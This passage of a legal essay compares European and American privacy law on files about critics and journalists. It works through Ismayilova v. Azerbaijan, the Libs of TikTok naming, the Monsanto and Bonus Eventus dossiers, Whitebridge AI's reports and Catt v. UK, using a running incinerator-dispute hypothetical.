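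The government also argued that it was not surprising that newspapers commented on Ismayilova, because she was a public figure. But the judges noted that people knew her for her journalism "and for that activity only", which made it hard to see any other motive for the threat, so the investigators should have checked for a connection with her work. The Court found a separate violation of Article 10, because governments must protect journalists well enough for them to speak without fear. A public role makes a libel claim harder to win in the United States, but it strengthened Ismayilova's privacy claim, since somebody had apparently used her private life to stop her public work.

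### The prosecutors' report

In April 2012 Ismayilova complained publicly about the lack of progress in the investigation. The prosecutors responded on 26 April by publishing a report on its status. The report contained her home address, her boyfriend's name and occupation, and the names of her landlord, brother and sister. It also listed friends and colleagues who had visited the flat, most of them with their occupations, and the people she had sublet it to, with what they had paid. In all, the prosecutors named fifteen people they had questioned.

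Ismayilova had supplied much of this information herself. She said she did so reluctantly, to help the investigation, after officials promised to keep it confidential. When she sued, an Azerbaijani court called the information "of a general character" and found no breach of her privacy.

The prosecutors had good reason to compile a file on Khadija Ismayilova, because anybody who had rented or visited the flat might have hidden a camera or noticed who did. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this and saw no problem with identifying or questioning her visitors. It found a violation in the publication of the results. The government said it had wanted to inform the public and prevent a negative opinion of the investigators. The judges replied that it could have described the steps taken, such as questioning witnesses and examining evidence, without publishing private details. The government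 had not explained the purpose of revealing her address and her partner's identity when somebody had just secretly filmed her at home.

As in the Finnish tax case, collecting information and publishing it needed separate justifications, and the same is true of private files. If the incinerator's operator receives a threatening email, its security staff may need to know whether the chemistry teacher sent it, but that would not give them a reason to share his address with the press office.

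The Court also held that a home address is part of private life, and that even public information can become so once authorities systematically file it. It considered the details the prosecutors had published "taken as a whole", so it did not have to decide whether a colleague's job title would be private on its own. Ismayilova had argued that the amount of detail gave readers a complete picture of her life.

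The judgment is less helpful on relatives and associates. The judges treated the fifteen names as part of Ismayilova's private life, but they did not decide what duties the prosecutors had to the fifteen people, because those people had not brought the case. Some of them had done nothing public beyond visiting a friend. Ismayilova also said that naming her contacts made it harder to communicate with them and so to do her job. That seems a strong argument for treating a journalist's associates with particular care, because a list of the people she talks to may help somebody find her sources.

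### The balancing criteria

Newspapers, unlike the prosecutors, have a free-speech interest to weigh against Ismayilova's privacy. In November 2012 *Səs*, a daily that described itself as the ruling party's "media trumpet", published an article attacking journalists who criticised parliament. The columnist compared Ismayilova to an Italian pornographic actress who had become a politician, and made up suggestive headlines about her and several opposition journalists. Ismayilova sued and lost in three Azerbaijani courts. The first reasoned that calling the article degrading could amount to forcing its author to think differently.

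In the European Court of Human Rights' *Khadija Ismayilova v. Azerbaijan (No. 3)* (2020), the judges applied criteria from two judgments of 7 February 2012. *Axel Springer AG v. Germany* concerned a television actor who played a police superintendent. Police had arrested him for possessing cocaine at the Munich beer festival, and German courts had banned a publisher's articles about it. The European judges found that the ban violated the publisher's freedom of expression. The other judgment concerned Princess Caroline of Monaco and her husband, who objected to a photograph of themselves on a skiing holiday, printed in a magazine with an article on how the family was behaving while her father, the reigning prince, was ill. German courts had allowed the photograph but banned two similar ones that served only to entertain. IHREC's *Case of Von Hannover v. Germany (No.2)* (2014), a case summary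 from Ireland's human rights commission, records that the Court found no violation of the couple's privacy.

**Contribution to a debate of general interest.** The actor's arrest was a public judicial fact, and the German courts could reasonably see the prince's illness as a matter of general interest. The columnist in *Səs* was ostensibly writing about parliament, but what he wrote about Ismayilova concerned only her private life. The judges could not see how it contributed to any legitimate public debate, and they distinguished what is in the public's interest from what the public might be interested in reading.

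**How well known the person is, and the subject of the report.** The actor was famous enough to count as a public figure, and playing a policeman added to the interest in his arrest. The government again pointed out that Ismayilova was well known too. This time the European Court of Human Rights answered directly that being a public figure cannot legitimise intrusions into private life, even for people who hold office. Fame therefore seems to favour publication mainly when the public has a legitimate interest in the subject of the report.

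**Prior conduct.** The actor had talked about his private life in interviews, which reduced the privacy he could expect. Ismayilova had never sought exposure for intimate matters that "were not relevant to the positions she had taken on public issues". This wording appears to leave room for exposing hypocrisy. For example, a campaigner who demands that the state punish adultery might have less protection for his own affair. *Səs* argued that Ismayilova's relationship set a bad example for the young, but the newspaper was applying its own view of how women should live, which she had not urged on others.

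**Content, form and consequences.** The articles about the actor mainly reported his arrest and sentence and did not insult him. *Səs* presented itself as a serious political newspaper, so the judges refused to treat its column as satire. They found that the column's only discernible aim was to attack Ismayilova on moral grounds or set her up for such an attack, and accepted that it had caused her serious distress and harmed her relationships and reputation.

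**How the information was obtained.** The Court considers this, along with accuracy, mainly when a publisher brings the complaint, and did not list it among the criteria it applied to *Səs*. It still mattered here because everything the columnist implied about Ismayilova came from a hidden camera, whereas a German prosecutor had confirmed the actor's arrest to the press. The government replied that the columnist had obtained nothing illegally and was commenting on information that was already available. The judges accepted that such damage is almost impossible to undo once information is out, but found no legitimate public interest in exploiting an existing breach to ridicule the victim and harm her further.

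That last finding rejects the defence that anything already online is fair to use. Reporters can still use some leaks, because the judges limited the finding to exploiting a breach to satisfy curiosity and said that responsible reporting on matters of public interest remains protected. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Bartnicki*, where the illegally intercepted call concerned a public labour dispute.

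Ismayilova won because the Azerbaijani courts had not properly weighed her privacy against the newspaper's freedom of expression. When national courts do weigh the two by these criteria, the European judges need strong reasons to overrule them, so different countries may reach different answers in close cases. Her case was not close, because almost any test would protect a woman from a newspaper that mocks her over a secretly filmed sex video. Her victory is therefore weak evidence of how the criteria would apply to the teacher's old debts, for example. The criteria are also meant for judging publications, although the questions about public debate and prior conduct would still help in deciding what belongs in an unpublished file.

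### Publicity given to private life in US law

American courts approach true private facts through a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 652D* (1977), part of an influential summary of US case law, calls it "publicity given to private life". A person who sues must show that:

- the defendant gave publicity to a matter concerning her private life;
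- a reasonable person would find this highly offensive; and
- the matter is not of legitimate concern to the public.

This tort is poorly suited to confidential files because it requires "publicity". The official comments, reproduced in SeltzerWiki's *Privacy Torts*, define publicity as telling the public at large, or so many people that the matter is substantially certain to become public knowledge. Telling one person or a small group is not enough, although telling one other person counts as publication in libel law. Under that definition, the incinerator's operator could send the teacher's medical history to its ten directors without committing this tort, but would risk liability if it printed the same history in a leaflet for the whole town. An Illinois appeal court applied the requirement less strictly in 1990, when it let a Motorola employee sue over the disclosure of her mastectomy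 to co-workers.

The First Amendment also limits the tort, though how far is uncertain. The Supreme Court ruled in *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975) that nobody can recover damages for the publicizing of facts in the public record, and the Restatement warned that courts had not settled whether liability for other true facts was constitutional. The tort is therefore particularly weak against files compiled from public records, whose practical obscurity gives nobody a right to sue.

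The same problem arises with things people do in public. In *Gill v. Hearst Publishing* (1953), the California Supreme Court rejected a claim by a couple after a magazine published a candid photograph of them embracing at their ice-cream stand in a Los Angeles market. The majority reasoned that there can be no privacy in what is already public, and that the magazine had merely shown the scene to a somewhat larger audience. Justice Carter objected in dissent that letting a few passers-by see you is not consent to being seen by millions of readers. His argument is much closer than the majority's to contextual integrity and to the European court's later decisions on photographs.

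Most of what remains depends on whether the information is newsworthy. In *Shulman v. Group W Productions, Inc.*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1998, a television producer had sent a cameraman with a rescue helicopter to a road accident. Ruth Shulman was trapped under her car with injuries that left her paraplegic. A microphone worn by the flight nurse recorded her saying that she wanted to die, and the programme broadcast it while she was still in hospital. She had not agreed to the recording or the broadcast.

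Shulman's claim over the broadcast failed. The court held that newsworthiness completely bars this kind of claim, and that the plaintiff must prove the material was not newsworthy. For someone who became newsworthy against her will, it asked whether the private facts were logically related to the newsworthy subject, and whether their intrusiveness was greatly out of proportion to their relevance. Rescue work was a matter of public interest, and Shulman's words and condition were part of the rescue. But the court let her pursue a separate intrusion claim over the recording of her conversations with the nurse and the filming inside the helicopter. Journalists had no constitutional privilege to intrude on her in that way, even if they could lawfully broadcast what they recorded.

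The logical relationship requirement resembles germaneness in libel law, except that it connects a fact to the subject of a story rather than to a person's role in a controversy. The chemistry teacher's medical history would be logically related to a programme about alcoholism among retired teachers, even though his treatment has no bearing on his argument against the incinerator. The requirement that intrusion not be greatly out of proportion might help him, since the producers could make the same point without naming him. But "great disproportion" is hard to show, and publishers get the benefit of the doubt.

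Ismayilova would probably have won an American claim over the video. The cameras were an obvious intrusion, publishing the footage was highly offensive, and the footage had no logical relationship to her reporting on corruption. A claim over the prosecutors' report would be harder to win, even if a private newspaper had published it. An address may be in a public record, and a court might not find a list of friends and their jobs highly offensive. European judges could consider the combined effect of these details on a woman who had just received a threat, but the American tort does not clearly provide for that.

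### Naming the person behind Libs of TikTok

The question is harder under both bodies of law when the private fact is a campaigner's name. Libs of TikTok was an anonymous Twitter account that reposted videos, mostly by liberal and LGBT people, for its followers to criticise or mock. By April 2022 it had more than 600,000 followers, conservative television hosts were using its material, and the press secretary of Florida's governor had praised it. Its owner had given interviews without revealing her name. Taylor Lorenz then identified her in the *Washington Post* as Chaya Raichik, who had worked in real estate. Lorenz did this partly by compiling scattered traces such as the account's earlier usernames and the registration of a related website.

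The first version of the article also linked to a record of Raichik's real-estate licence, through which readers could reach further personal details. The newspaper later removed the link. The case for publishing Raichik's name is quite different from the case for publishing the link, but in many of the arguments that followed, people treated the two as a single act of doxxing.

Critics of the naming had serious points. Anonymous political writing has a long history in the United States, where the Supreme Court upheld a right to distribute unsigned leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). That right restrains only governments, but the reason for it, that people with unpopular opinions may fear retaliation, also applies when a newspaper exposes someone. Readers could judge the account's posts without knowing who chose them. Raichik also accused Lorenz of harassing her relatives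 at their homes. Lorenz defended knocking on doors as ordinary reporting, and it is a normal way for a reporter to confirm someone's identity. But relatives who have no part in a campaign still have reason to resent it.

Defenders of the article argued that the account had become a political force whose owner answered to nobody. The *Post* said she had significantly influenced public debate. Knowing who runs such an account lets readers ask about her motives, funding and connections with the politicians who use her material. The account had also drawn much hostile attention to teachers and other people whose videos had previously reached small audiences. Its supporters could reply that those people had posted the videos themselves. But a newspaper could make the same "already public" argument about old usernames and licence records, so it is difficult to accept the argument for the account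 and reject it for the article.

Under the European criteria, Raichik's name was strongly connected to a debate of general interest, and Lorenz found it without using a hidden camera. It is harder to say how well known Raichik was, because hundreds of thousands of people knew the account but very few knew her. Her prior conduct supports both sides, since she had sought influence and press coverage while refusing to be identified. Influence on this scale probably outweighed her wish for anonymity. Under the American tort, her claim would almost certainly fail, because the identity of an influential campaigner is a matter of legitimate public concern and is logically related to a story about the campaign.

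The American test is less helpful with smaller accounts. If one of the teacher's neighbours posted anonymously about the incinerator to forty followers, her name would be just as logically related to a story about her posts. European courts ask how well known a person is, which gives a judge a reason to treat the neighbour differently, and an editor should ask this too.

The link to the licence record is much harder to defend. Readers learned something about who was behind the account from Raichik's occupation, and the record may have helped Lorenz confirm that she had the right person. But she could have written that she had checked the record without linking to it, much as the Azerbaijani prosecutors could have described their investigation without printing an address. American law would probably protect the link anyway if the record was public. The newspaper could still remove it without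 depriving readers of anything they needed to know.

Removing the link left some of the risk, because anyone who has a person's name can search licence records for it. An editor who identifies an anonymous campaigner has to expect that some readers will do this. This is a reason to name only people with considerable influence, as well as to be careful about which details appear beside the name.

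## Company files on critics: Monsanto and Bonus Eventus

A company that keeps a file on a critic and shows it only to its own staff faces little risk of liability under the American privacy tort, which requires publicity. European data protection law constrains it much more, mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In 2021 the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, applied the GDPR to a file that the agrochemical company Monsanto had commissioned on journalists, activists and other people in the debate over its weedkiller glyphosate.

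### The Monsanto file

Monsanto hired the public relations firm FleishmanHillard in 2013. In 2016 and 2017, during the debate over renewing the European Commission's approval of glyphosate, the firm compiled a file to help Monsanto lobby for renewal. BDK Advokati's *CNIL refuses to let Monsanto off the hook*, a law firm's account of the regulator's decision, says the file covered more than 200 people, including politicians, journalists, activists, scientists and farmers.

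According to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Monsanto Company*, the entries gave each person's organisation and position, business address, office and mobile telephone numbers, business email address and sometimes a Twitter account. FleishmanHillard also scored each person from 1 to 5 for influence, credibility and support for Monsanto on six subjects, which Adam's *CNIL fines Monsanto Company, July 26th 2021* lists as agriculture, pesticides, genetically modified organisms, the environment, food and health. A comment field had room for the events people had attended, their colleagues and the articles they had published.

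Most of this is published work or professional facts. The scores are different because they record FleishmanHillard's opinions of people rather than anything those people had said or done. They also show that the file was meant to help Monsanto decide how to deal with each person. It would be worth calling a scientist who scored 5 for influence and 3 for support, and preparing for opposition from one who scored 5 and 1. Bloomberg's *Monsanto Fined For Illegally Keeping Tabs on Politicians, Media* describes the people listed as ones whose help Monsanto was seeking, so the file wasn't simply a list of enemies. Still, a journalist who learned that a company she covers had scored her credibility could reasonably wonder who else had seen the score.

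*Le Monde* and the television channel France 2 revealed the file in May 2019. The next day, the French Human Rights League (LDH) announced a criminal complaint in a statement, *Monsanto* (2019), which said that the file seemed to include home addresses and unlisted telephone numbers. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's summary mentions only business addresses. Both could describe the same entries, since farmers and activists often work from home, but the League may also have been wrong about the home addresses.

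Bayer, which had bought Monsanto in 2018, told the people on the list about it in mid-2019. Its lawyers found similar lists with nearly 1,500 names, mostly of people in the EU. The French file included senators, and the president of the French Senate asked its ethics committee whether Monsanto had broken the code of conduct for lobbyists. The Comité de déontologie parlementaire du Sénat (2019) replied that it had no jurisdiction, because Monsanto had not been on the public register of lobbyists before Bayer absorbed it.

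### The CNIL's decision of July 2021

Seven people complained to the CNIL, which fined Monsanto €400,000 on 26 July 2021. It did not find the file itself unlawful. Nor did it require the consent of the people listed, because the GDPR also allows a company to use personal data for a legitimate interest, provided that the person's interests and rights do not outweigh it. CNIL's *Tables Informatique et Libertés* (2023), the regulator's digest of case law and its own decisions, confirms that a company may rely on this ground to identify influential people for lobbying.

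Much of that weighing depends on what people could reasonably expect. The International Business Times reports that the CNIL said such lists should include only people who could expect to appear on them because of their public standing or the sector they work in. That would cover a columnist who writes about pesticides but not her sister. This resembles the idea behind limited-purpose public figures, but under the GDPR a public role only helps to justify the file, and the person keeps every right over its contents.

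Monsanto had violated one of those rights, set out in Article 14 of the GDPR. When a company obtains personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned, it must tell that person who holds the data, why, and where it came from, normally within a month. Monsanto told nobody for about three years, and the people on the list learned of it from journalists. The CNIL also found a breach of Article 28, which sets the terms a contract must include when one company handles personal data for another. Several of Monsanto's agreements with FleishmanHillard mentioned personal data, but none included the required terms.

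Monsanto argued that the file was older than the GDPR, and produced metadata showing that nobody had changed it since 2017. But the GDPR also governs storage, so it covers old files that a company keeps without changing them. Monsanto still had this file after May 2018, when the regulation took effect.

Monsanto also argued that FleishmanHillard was the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use the data and so has to inform people. FleishmanHillard had used its own methods and presented itself as a controller on its website. The CNIL found from the two companies' emails that Monsanto had helped to choose the people in the file, made very specific requests and received progress reports. Monsanto had set the file's purpose and supervised the work, so it was the controller even if its contractor had designed much of the file. Otherwise any company could avoid the duty to inform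 people by hiring someone else to compile its files.

Monsanto's remaining arguments were that the data were public, that the people listed could have expected such a file, that it had never used the file and that those people would have had little interest in hearing about it. According to BDK Advokati, the CNIL considered the first three irrelevant to whether Monsanto had to inform people. The GDPR makes an exception where informing people is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the purpose of the file. Monsanto could not claim that informing people was impossible or too much effort, because the file consisted largely of contact details. Having many people to inform may not be an excuse either. In 2014 France's highest administrative court rejected the same argument from the publisher of a telephone directory that had added social media data on twenty-five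 million people, because the publisher also had their contact details.

The duty to inform addresses secrecy, which defamation law does not. Once the incinerator's operator has told the chemistry teacher about its file, he can demand a copy, have mistakes corrected and object to the whole file. If he objects, the operator must stop using it unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. But a letter from a large company saying that it keeps a file on you may sound like a warning, and some people would probably campaign less after getting one. A secret file is worse, because the operator can use it against him without giving him any chance to object.

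The CNIL fined Monsanto for not telling people about the files and for problems with its contracts. The decision left open whether a company may grade a journalist's credibility if it tells her about the grade. The fine was small for a company of that size, and the GDPR Enforcement Tracker ranks it 268th of 3,050. When the CNIL discussed the decision with specialists in 2022, participants said it was difficult in practice to inform people individually and called for guidance.

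### Four entries under the legitimate-interest test

The EU's Court of Justice explained the legitimate-interest test in *Rīgas satiksme* (2017), where a trolleybus company wanted to identify a taxi passenger who had opened a door into its trolleybus, so that it could sue. A company must have a legitimate interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must check that the other person's interests and rights do not override its own. Suppose the incinerator dispute took place in an EU country and the operator opened a file on its critics to answer their objections.

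The teacher publishes an article in the local newspaper about the missing emissions data. It is clearly fair for the operator to keep a copy on file. Answering criticism is a lawful and specific aim, and the operator can hardly do it without the article. The teacher also wrote it for people to read, including the operator.

When the water reporter starts to cover the dispute, the operator records the office email address that her newspaper prints under her articles, so that it can send her statements and corrections. This entry also passes, because the address is the obvious way to reach her and reporters expect to hear from the companies they write about. The operator still has to tell her that it has recorded the address. Her private mobile number would be harder to justify, because the operator can already reach her at work. The same doubt applies to the mobile numbers in the Monsanto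 file, unless their owners had given them out for professional use.

The operator then notes which political party the teacher belongs to. A legitimate interest is not enough to justify this, because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of information about political opinions, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, and another covers information that the person has "manifestly made public". Even if the teacher had announced his membership publicly, the operator would still have to show that it needed the fact, and his party has no bearing on whether the emissions data are complete.

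His opposition to the incinerator may also be a political opinion. French judges have set some limits on what counts, ruling in 2004 that a record of whether someone voted does not reveal political opinions. A score for how far someone supports a company's position in a regulatory debate seems much closer to revealing one. The specialists who met at the CNIL in 2022 also discussed Article 9, but the fine did not depend on it.

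Finally, the operator writes down the name of the teacher's daughter. This entry fails because the operator doesn't need her name to answer anything her father has said. The Court of Justice has been strict about naming relatives even when there was a much better reason to name them. In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which the heads of publicly funded bodies declared their private interests and an ethics commission published the declarations online. According to CNIL's digest, the court thought that publishing the names of spouses, partners and close associates went beyond what was strictly necessary.

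The reporter's husband, the pump salesman, is a harder case. By the court's reasoning, a contractor who wanted to raise her conflict of interest could record, without naming him, that her husband supplies the state. Relatives also have their own rights. To justify the daughter's entry, the operator would have to consider her interests rather than her father's. It would also have to write to tell her that she was in the file. Few companies would want to send that letter, so having to send it may deter them more than the test does.

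### Opinions a person has "manifestly made public"

The exception for information that somebody has manifestly made public matters a lot to activists, because much of their work is stating opinions in public. The Court of Justice has interpreted it narrowly. In a 2023 case about Meta, the owner of Facebook, it held that people do not make their interests public merely by visiting a website. Clicking a "like" button counts only if the user had already made an explicit and informed choice to let an unlimited number of people see such data. The teacher's testimony at a public hearing meets this standard, but a "like" that he left under default settings probably doesn't.

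The court set a further limit in *Schrems v. Meta* (2024). Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy lawyer, had mentioned at a public panel discussion that he is gay. He had not put this on his Facebook profile, but he received advertisements aimed at gay people. Meta was also collecting data about his activity on other companies' websites and apps. The court accepted that he might have made his sexual orientation manifestly public by speaking about it, but ruled that his statement did not entitle Meta to personalise its advertising using other data about his sexual orientation gathered elsewhere.

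So disclosing one fact about a subject does not make everything else about it fair to compile. If the teacher told a hearing that he had once been treated for alcoholism, perhaps to explain a gap in his career, the operator might be able to record the remark. It could not treat the remark as permission to find out which clinic he attended or whether he had relapsed, because that information would come from outside the public hearing. The judgment concerned a platform that combined data on a huge scale for advertising, so applying it to a file of a few pages extends it, but the same reasoning seems to apply.

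The exception also applies poorly to scores. A scientist who writes against glyphosate has made her opposition public, but not a company's estimate of how strong it is, particularly if the company based the estimate on the events she attended and the people she worked with.

### The profiles on Bonus Eventus

In 2024 journalists exposed files on critics of the same industry that covered much more of the critics' private lives. The files were on Bonus Eventus, an invitation-only web portal run by v-Fluence, a reputation-management firm in St Louis, Missouri. The firm's head, Jay Byrne, had earlier worked in public relations at Monsanto. Lighthouse Reports (2024), a nonprofit newsroom, investigated the portal with partners including *Le Monde* and the Guardian's US edition.

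The portal had profiles of more than 500 environmental advocates, scientists, politicians and others whom the industry saw as opponents of pesticides and genetically modified crops. They included the American food writers Michael Pollan and Mark Bittman, the Indian environmentalist Vandana Shiva, the Nigerian activist Nnimmo Bassey and two former UN special rapporteurs. According to Thin Ink's *Inside The Spin Machine*, many profiles gave the names of family members, telephone numbers, home addresses and house values. Gillam, who co-wrote the investigation, says the profiles also included the identities of children, one person's marital problems and an old speeding ticket.

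More than 1,000 members had access to the portal. The New Lede's *Profiling of pesticide industry opponents halted after company practices exposed* says that they included executives of the largest agrochemical companies, their lobbyists, academics, and staff of US regulatory and policy agencies, and that the profiles often contained false and derogatory claims. Most of these descriptions come from journalists who took part in the investigation and were attacked in a post on the portal before their story appeared, so they are not neutral observers. But the journalists had obtained court records and internal emails, and v-Fluence did not dispute in its response that the profiles existed.

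Some of v-Fluence's funding was public. Lighthouse Reports' *Defend or be damned* traces a little over $400,000 that the International Food Policy Research Institute paid the company between about 2013 and 2019, under a programme funded by the US Agency for International Development to introduce genetically modified crops in poorer countries. The work included setting up a "private social network portal" and countering critics of modern farming methods in Africa and Asia. Constitutional limits apply when a government keeps such records itself, but they do not bind a private contractor in the same way.

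The Monsanto file mainly showed lobbyists whom to contact and what to expect from them. A home address doesn't help with that if the file already has an office number, and a child's name doesn't help at all. If a compiler wants to show whether a campaigner profits from campaigning, her income from the campaign is better evidence than the value of her house. The choice of readers made matters worse, because an official at a regulatory agency could read derogatory claims about a scientist shortly before the scientist gave evidence, and the scientist would not know why the official seemed doubtful.

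Most of the home and family details would fail the GDPR's necessity test. Recording the speeding ticket might break a separate rule, because the Court of Justice held in 2021 that drivers' penalty points count as data about criminal offences, which private companies may use only where the law specifically allows it. But the GDPR applies to companies outside the EU only in certain cases, such as when they monitor people's behaviour inside the EU, so it would probably do little to protect Bassey in Nigeria or Pollan in California.

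Pollan would have a weaker case under American law. For the privacy tort he would have to show publicity, and it is debatable whether sharing something with 1,000 invited members counts. House values and speeding tickets are usually in public records, which also weakens any claim over them. He would have a stronger claim over marital problems, since they are private and have no logical relationship to pesticides. Defamation law covers the false claims, but most of the people profiled were well known for their part in this debate, so they would have to prove actual malice for any statement germane to it. They also could sue only over statements they knew about, and until 2024 they probably knew of none.

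Publicity ended the profiling before any court had ruled on it. SEJ's *US-Funded Group Attacking Pesticide Critics Shuts Down After Guardian Probe* reports that v-Fluence, facing widespread backlash, said it was closing what it called a "stakeholder wiki". Byrne described the coverage as a smear campaign. When the investigation appeared, he, the firm and the pesticide maker Syngenta were defendants in an American lawsuit that accuses them of suppressing information about the health risks of the weedkiller paraquat. Even a judgment against them in that case would not decide whether a company may compile its critics' home addresses.

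### The exemption for journalism

If the rules that would have protected the people on Bonus Eventus applied in full to the water reporter, her job would be close to impossible. She would have to notify a contractor within a month of opening a file on him. He could then demand a copy, see what she had found and perhaps work out who had told her. Article 85 of the GDPR therefore requires EU countries to exempt journalism, and academic, artistic and literary work, where exemptions are necessary to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. Each country writes its own exemptions, and France's journalism exemption covers people who practise journalism professionally and follow the profession's ethical rules.

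The Court of Justice defines journalism more broadly. In its 2008 judgment on the Finnish tax data, it said that an activity is journalistic if its object is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, in any medium and whether or not for profit. *Buivids* (2019) concerned a man who filmed police officers taking his statement at a Latvian station and posted the video on YouTube. The court held that this might count as journalism, even though he was not a professional journalist, if his sole aim was to inform the public. It also warned that not everything people post online is journalism. The teacher could use the same argument if he compiled a file on the operator's safety record for a public report.

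Bonus Eventus would fail this definition because v-Fluence kept the profiles from the public. Oddly, v-Fluence would have had a better claim to be doing journalism if it had put them on an open website, where they could have done more damage. But an exemption probably applies only as far as free expression needs it. An openly published critique of Shiva's arguments, with her funding and past statements, could qualify even if an agrochemical company paid for it. Her home address would not qualify, even if it appeared on the same page.

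A newspaper can also lose the exemption by changing how it uses a file. If it sold the reporter's notes on the contractor to a rival bidder, it would be acting as an information broker, and the contractor should regain the rights that the exemption had suspended.

### Whitebridge AI's reports on anyone

FleishmanHillard compiled its file for one client with one purpose, whereas Whitebridge AI, a company in Vilnius, sells files to anyone who pays. noyb (2025), the Vienna-based privacy organisation that Schrems founded, complained to the Lithuanian data protection authority about two Whitebridge services. One produces a report on a person's "online presence". The other monitors the person's online activity in real time and notifies the customer of anything new, so the incinerator's operator could receive an alert each time the teacher posted.

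The complaint is on behalf of people who asked Whitebridge for their data and got no reply. According to noyb's *C102 Whitebridge.ai*, noyb then bought reports on them and found entries about "dangerous political content" and "sexual nudity". The complainants said these were false and asked for corrections but did not get them. noyb's *Whitebridge.ai* alleges breaches of several GDPR provisions, including Article 9, and objects to the company's demand for a kind of electronic signature that EU law does not require. The Record's *European AI company's 'reputation reports' are inaccurate and illegal, watchdog claims* reports that Whitebridge advertised its product as "kinda scary" to persuade people to pay for reports on themselves.

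According to noyb, Whitebridge relies on its freedom to conduct a business. That is a right under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but not one of the legal grounds the GDPR lists for using personal data. It could count as an interest in the legitimate-interest test, since the Court of Justice has accepted that commercial interests may be legitimate. The rest of the test is harder to meet, because whether a customer needs a fact about the teacher depends on what the customer wants to do, and a company that sells to anyone usually doesn't know that. It would send the same report to the operator checking the teacher's qualifications and to a man planning to wait outside the teacher's house.

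Reasonable expectations are also an argument against Whitebridge. Clearview AI built a facial recognition service from photographs on the web. When the CNIL acted against the company, it said that people who post pictures may expect others to look at them occasionally, but do not expect a company to feed the pictures into such software. A prominent campaigner might expect opponents to read her posts, but someone with forty followers has less reason to expect a stranger to buy a report interpreting theirs.

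Some people post on social media for everyone to see, and a campaign's page is meant to attract strangers, so a noyb lawyer was too sweeping in telling Lithuania's public broadcaster, LRT (2025), that what people share there is not public data. Under the court's 2023 judgment on Meta, the answer depends on what the user deliberately chose to make public. An automated service would therefore have to separate the teacher's campaign page from his family photographs before using anything that reveals his politics or health. noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending more than four months after filing.

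## Government files on protesters and reporters

A company with a file on a critic can argue with him, lobby against him or embarrass him, but a government can also arrest him, search him at the border and, if he is a foreigner, deport him. Police and immigration officers have kept files on protesters that consisted mostly of public acts and statements, the entries a company can most easily justify. The treatment of those files shows whether leaving out debts, relatives and medical history is enough to make a file fair.

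### John Catt and the "Extremism database"

John Catt, born in 1925, joined the British peace movement in 1948 and regularly went to demonstrations for the next sixty years. From 2005 he took part in protests by Smash EDO, a group trying to close a weapons-component factory in Brighton, where he lived. Some of these protests involved serious disorder and crime. Police twice arrested Catt for obstructing the highway, but no court ever convicted him, and the police did not think he was violent.

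In March 2010 Catt used data protection law to ask the police what they held on him. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), the police disclosed sixty-six entries from a national "Extremism database", covering about four and a half years. Most gave his name, date of birth and address and noted his presence at a demonstration. Some described his appearance, and there was one photograph. Thirteen entries concerned events other than the factory protests, including a trade union conference, a demonstration at the Labour Party conference in Bournemouth and a protest about Gaza.

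Catt asked the police to delete the entries, and they refused without giving reasons. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favor in 2014. The judges found it striking that the officer responsible for the database never said that the information on Catt had helped the police. A year later the UK Supreme Court reversed that decision by four votes to one.

Lord Sumption, who wrote the leading opinion, considered the invasion of privacy minor. The entries contained nothing intimate, and the police had used no intrusive methods to get them. The entries recorded what Catt had done openly, at events where participants mainly wanted to show the public their support for a cause. Sumption accepted that the police sometimes need information on people with clean records, for example to find witnesses or to study how a group associated with violence organises itself. Officers often can't tell which details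 matter until a pattern appears. He also thought the entries did Catt little harm, since the police did not pass them to employers or use them for political purposes.

Lady Hale agreed with him, but she relied on the entries being scattered through reports on events and on other people. She wrote that a single record of everything the police held on Catt would need "particular justification" because it might discourage peaceful protest, and she would probably have found such a record unlawful. That distinction seems weak, because the police found sixty-six mentions of Catt when he asked for them, and an officer could presumably have done the same at any time. The EU's Court of Justice had reasoned similarly about search results for a person's name.

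In 2019 seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that the United Kingdom had violated Catt's right to private life by keeping information about him. They did not object to the police collecting it, because he had repeatedly and publicly aligned himself with a violent group and the police could not judge the value of information before they had it.

The police had to keep entries for at least six years and then review them, but had no deadline for deleting them. The judges saw no clear sign that anyone had carried out meaningful reviews. Catt's right to request deletion had achieved little. The government also admitted that the police had held four more records mentioning him than the British courts knew about, which made the safeguards look even worse. One described his presence at five events that Smash EDO had not organised, and two concerned other people's references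 to his lawsuit.

The government argued that finding and deleting every entry would be too burdensome. The judges pointed out that the police had already deleted a large number of records after a critical inspection in 2012. They added that a government may not build a database that is hard to edit and then use that difficulty to justify keeping its contents.

The judges also disagreed with Sumption about how sensitive the entries were. A record that someone attended a demonstration reveals a political opinion. European law gives political opinions extra protection whether or not people hide them, presumably because governments have often used them to pick out opponents. The police had not kept to their own definition of domestic extremism, which covered crimes committed to further a protest campaign "outside the democratic process". They had recorded attendance at union and party conferences,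 which are part of that process. The judges concluded that keeping such records must have had a chilling effect, discouraging people from protesting.

Judge Pauliine Koskelo, joined by one colleague, thought the more basic problem was the law itself. It let British police store information for "policing purposes", which is so vague that asking whether an entry is necessary means little. Koskelo also thought the facts being public was not decisive, because the need to protect them often depends on how somebody combines and uses them.

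Statewatch quotes Catt's lawyer as saying that people believed the database also included journalists. A reporter would have a stronger case than Catt against having her information collected, because she goes to a protest to cover it and has not aligned herself with anyone.

### Recording what anyone can see

Many people would still side with Sumption. An officer at a march is allowed to look at the crowd like anybody else, so it seems odd to forbid him to write down what he sees. This objection is partly right. If somebody cuts the fence at the incinerator site during a protest, the police need to know who was there, and the teacher may be a useful witness even if he disapproves of what happened. Notes made at the time could also clear the teacher if the operator accused him of cutting the fence.

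But an officer who keeps a searchable record does much more than look. Most bystanders will forget the teacher within a week, and few of them also saw him at last year's union conference and at the planning hearing. With a police database, officers who attended none of these events can connect them years later. The teacher wanted public attention for his argument about emissions, which people can follow without knowing his date of birth.

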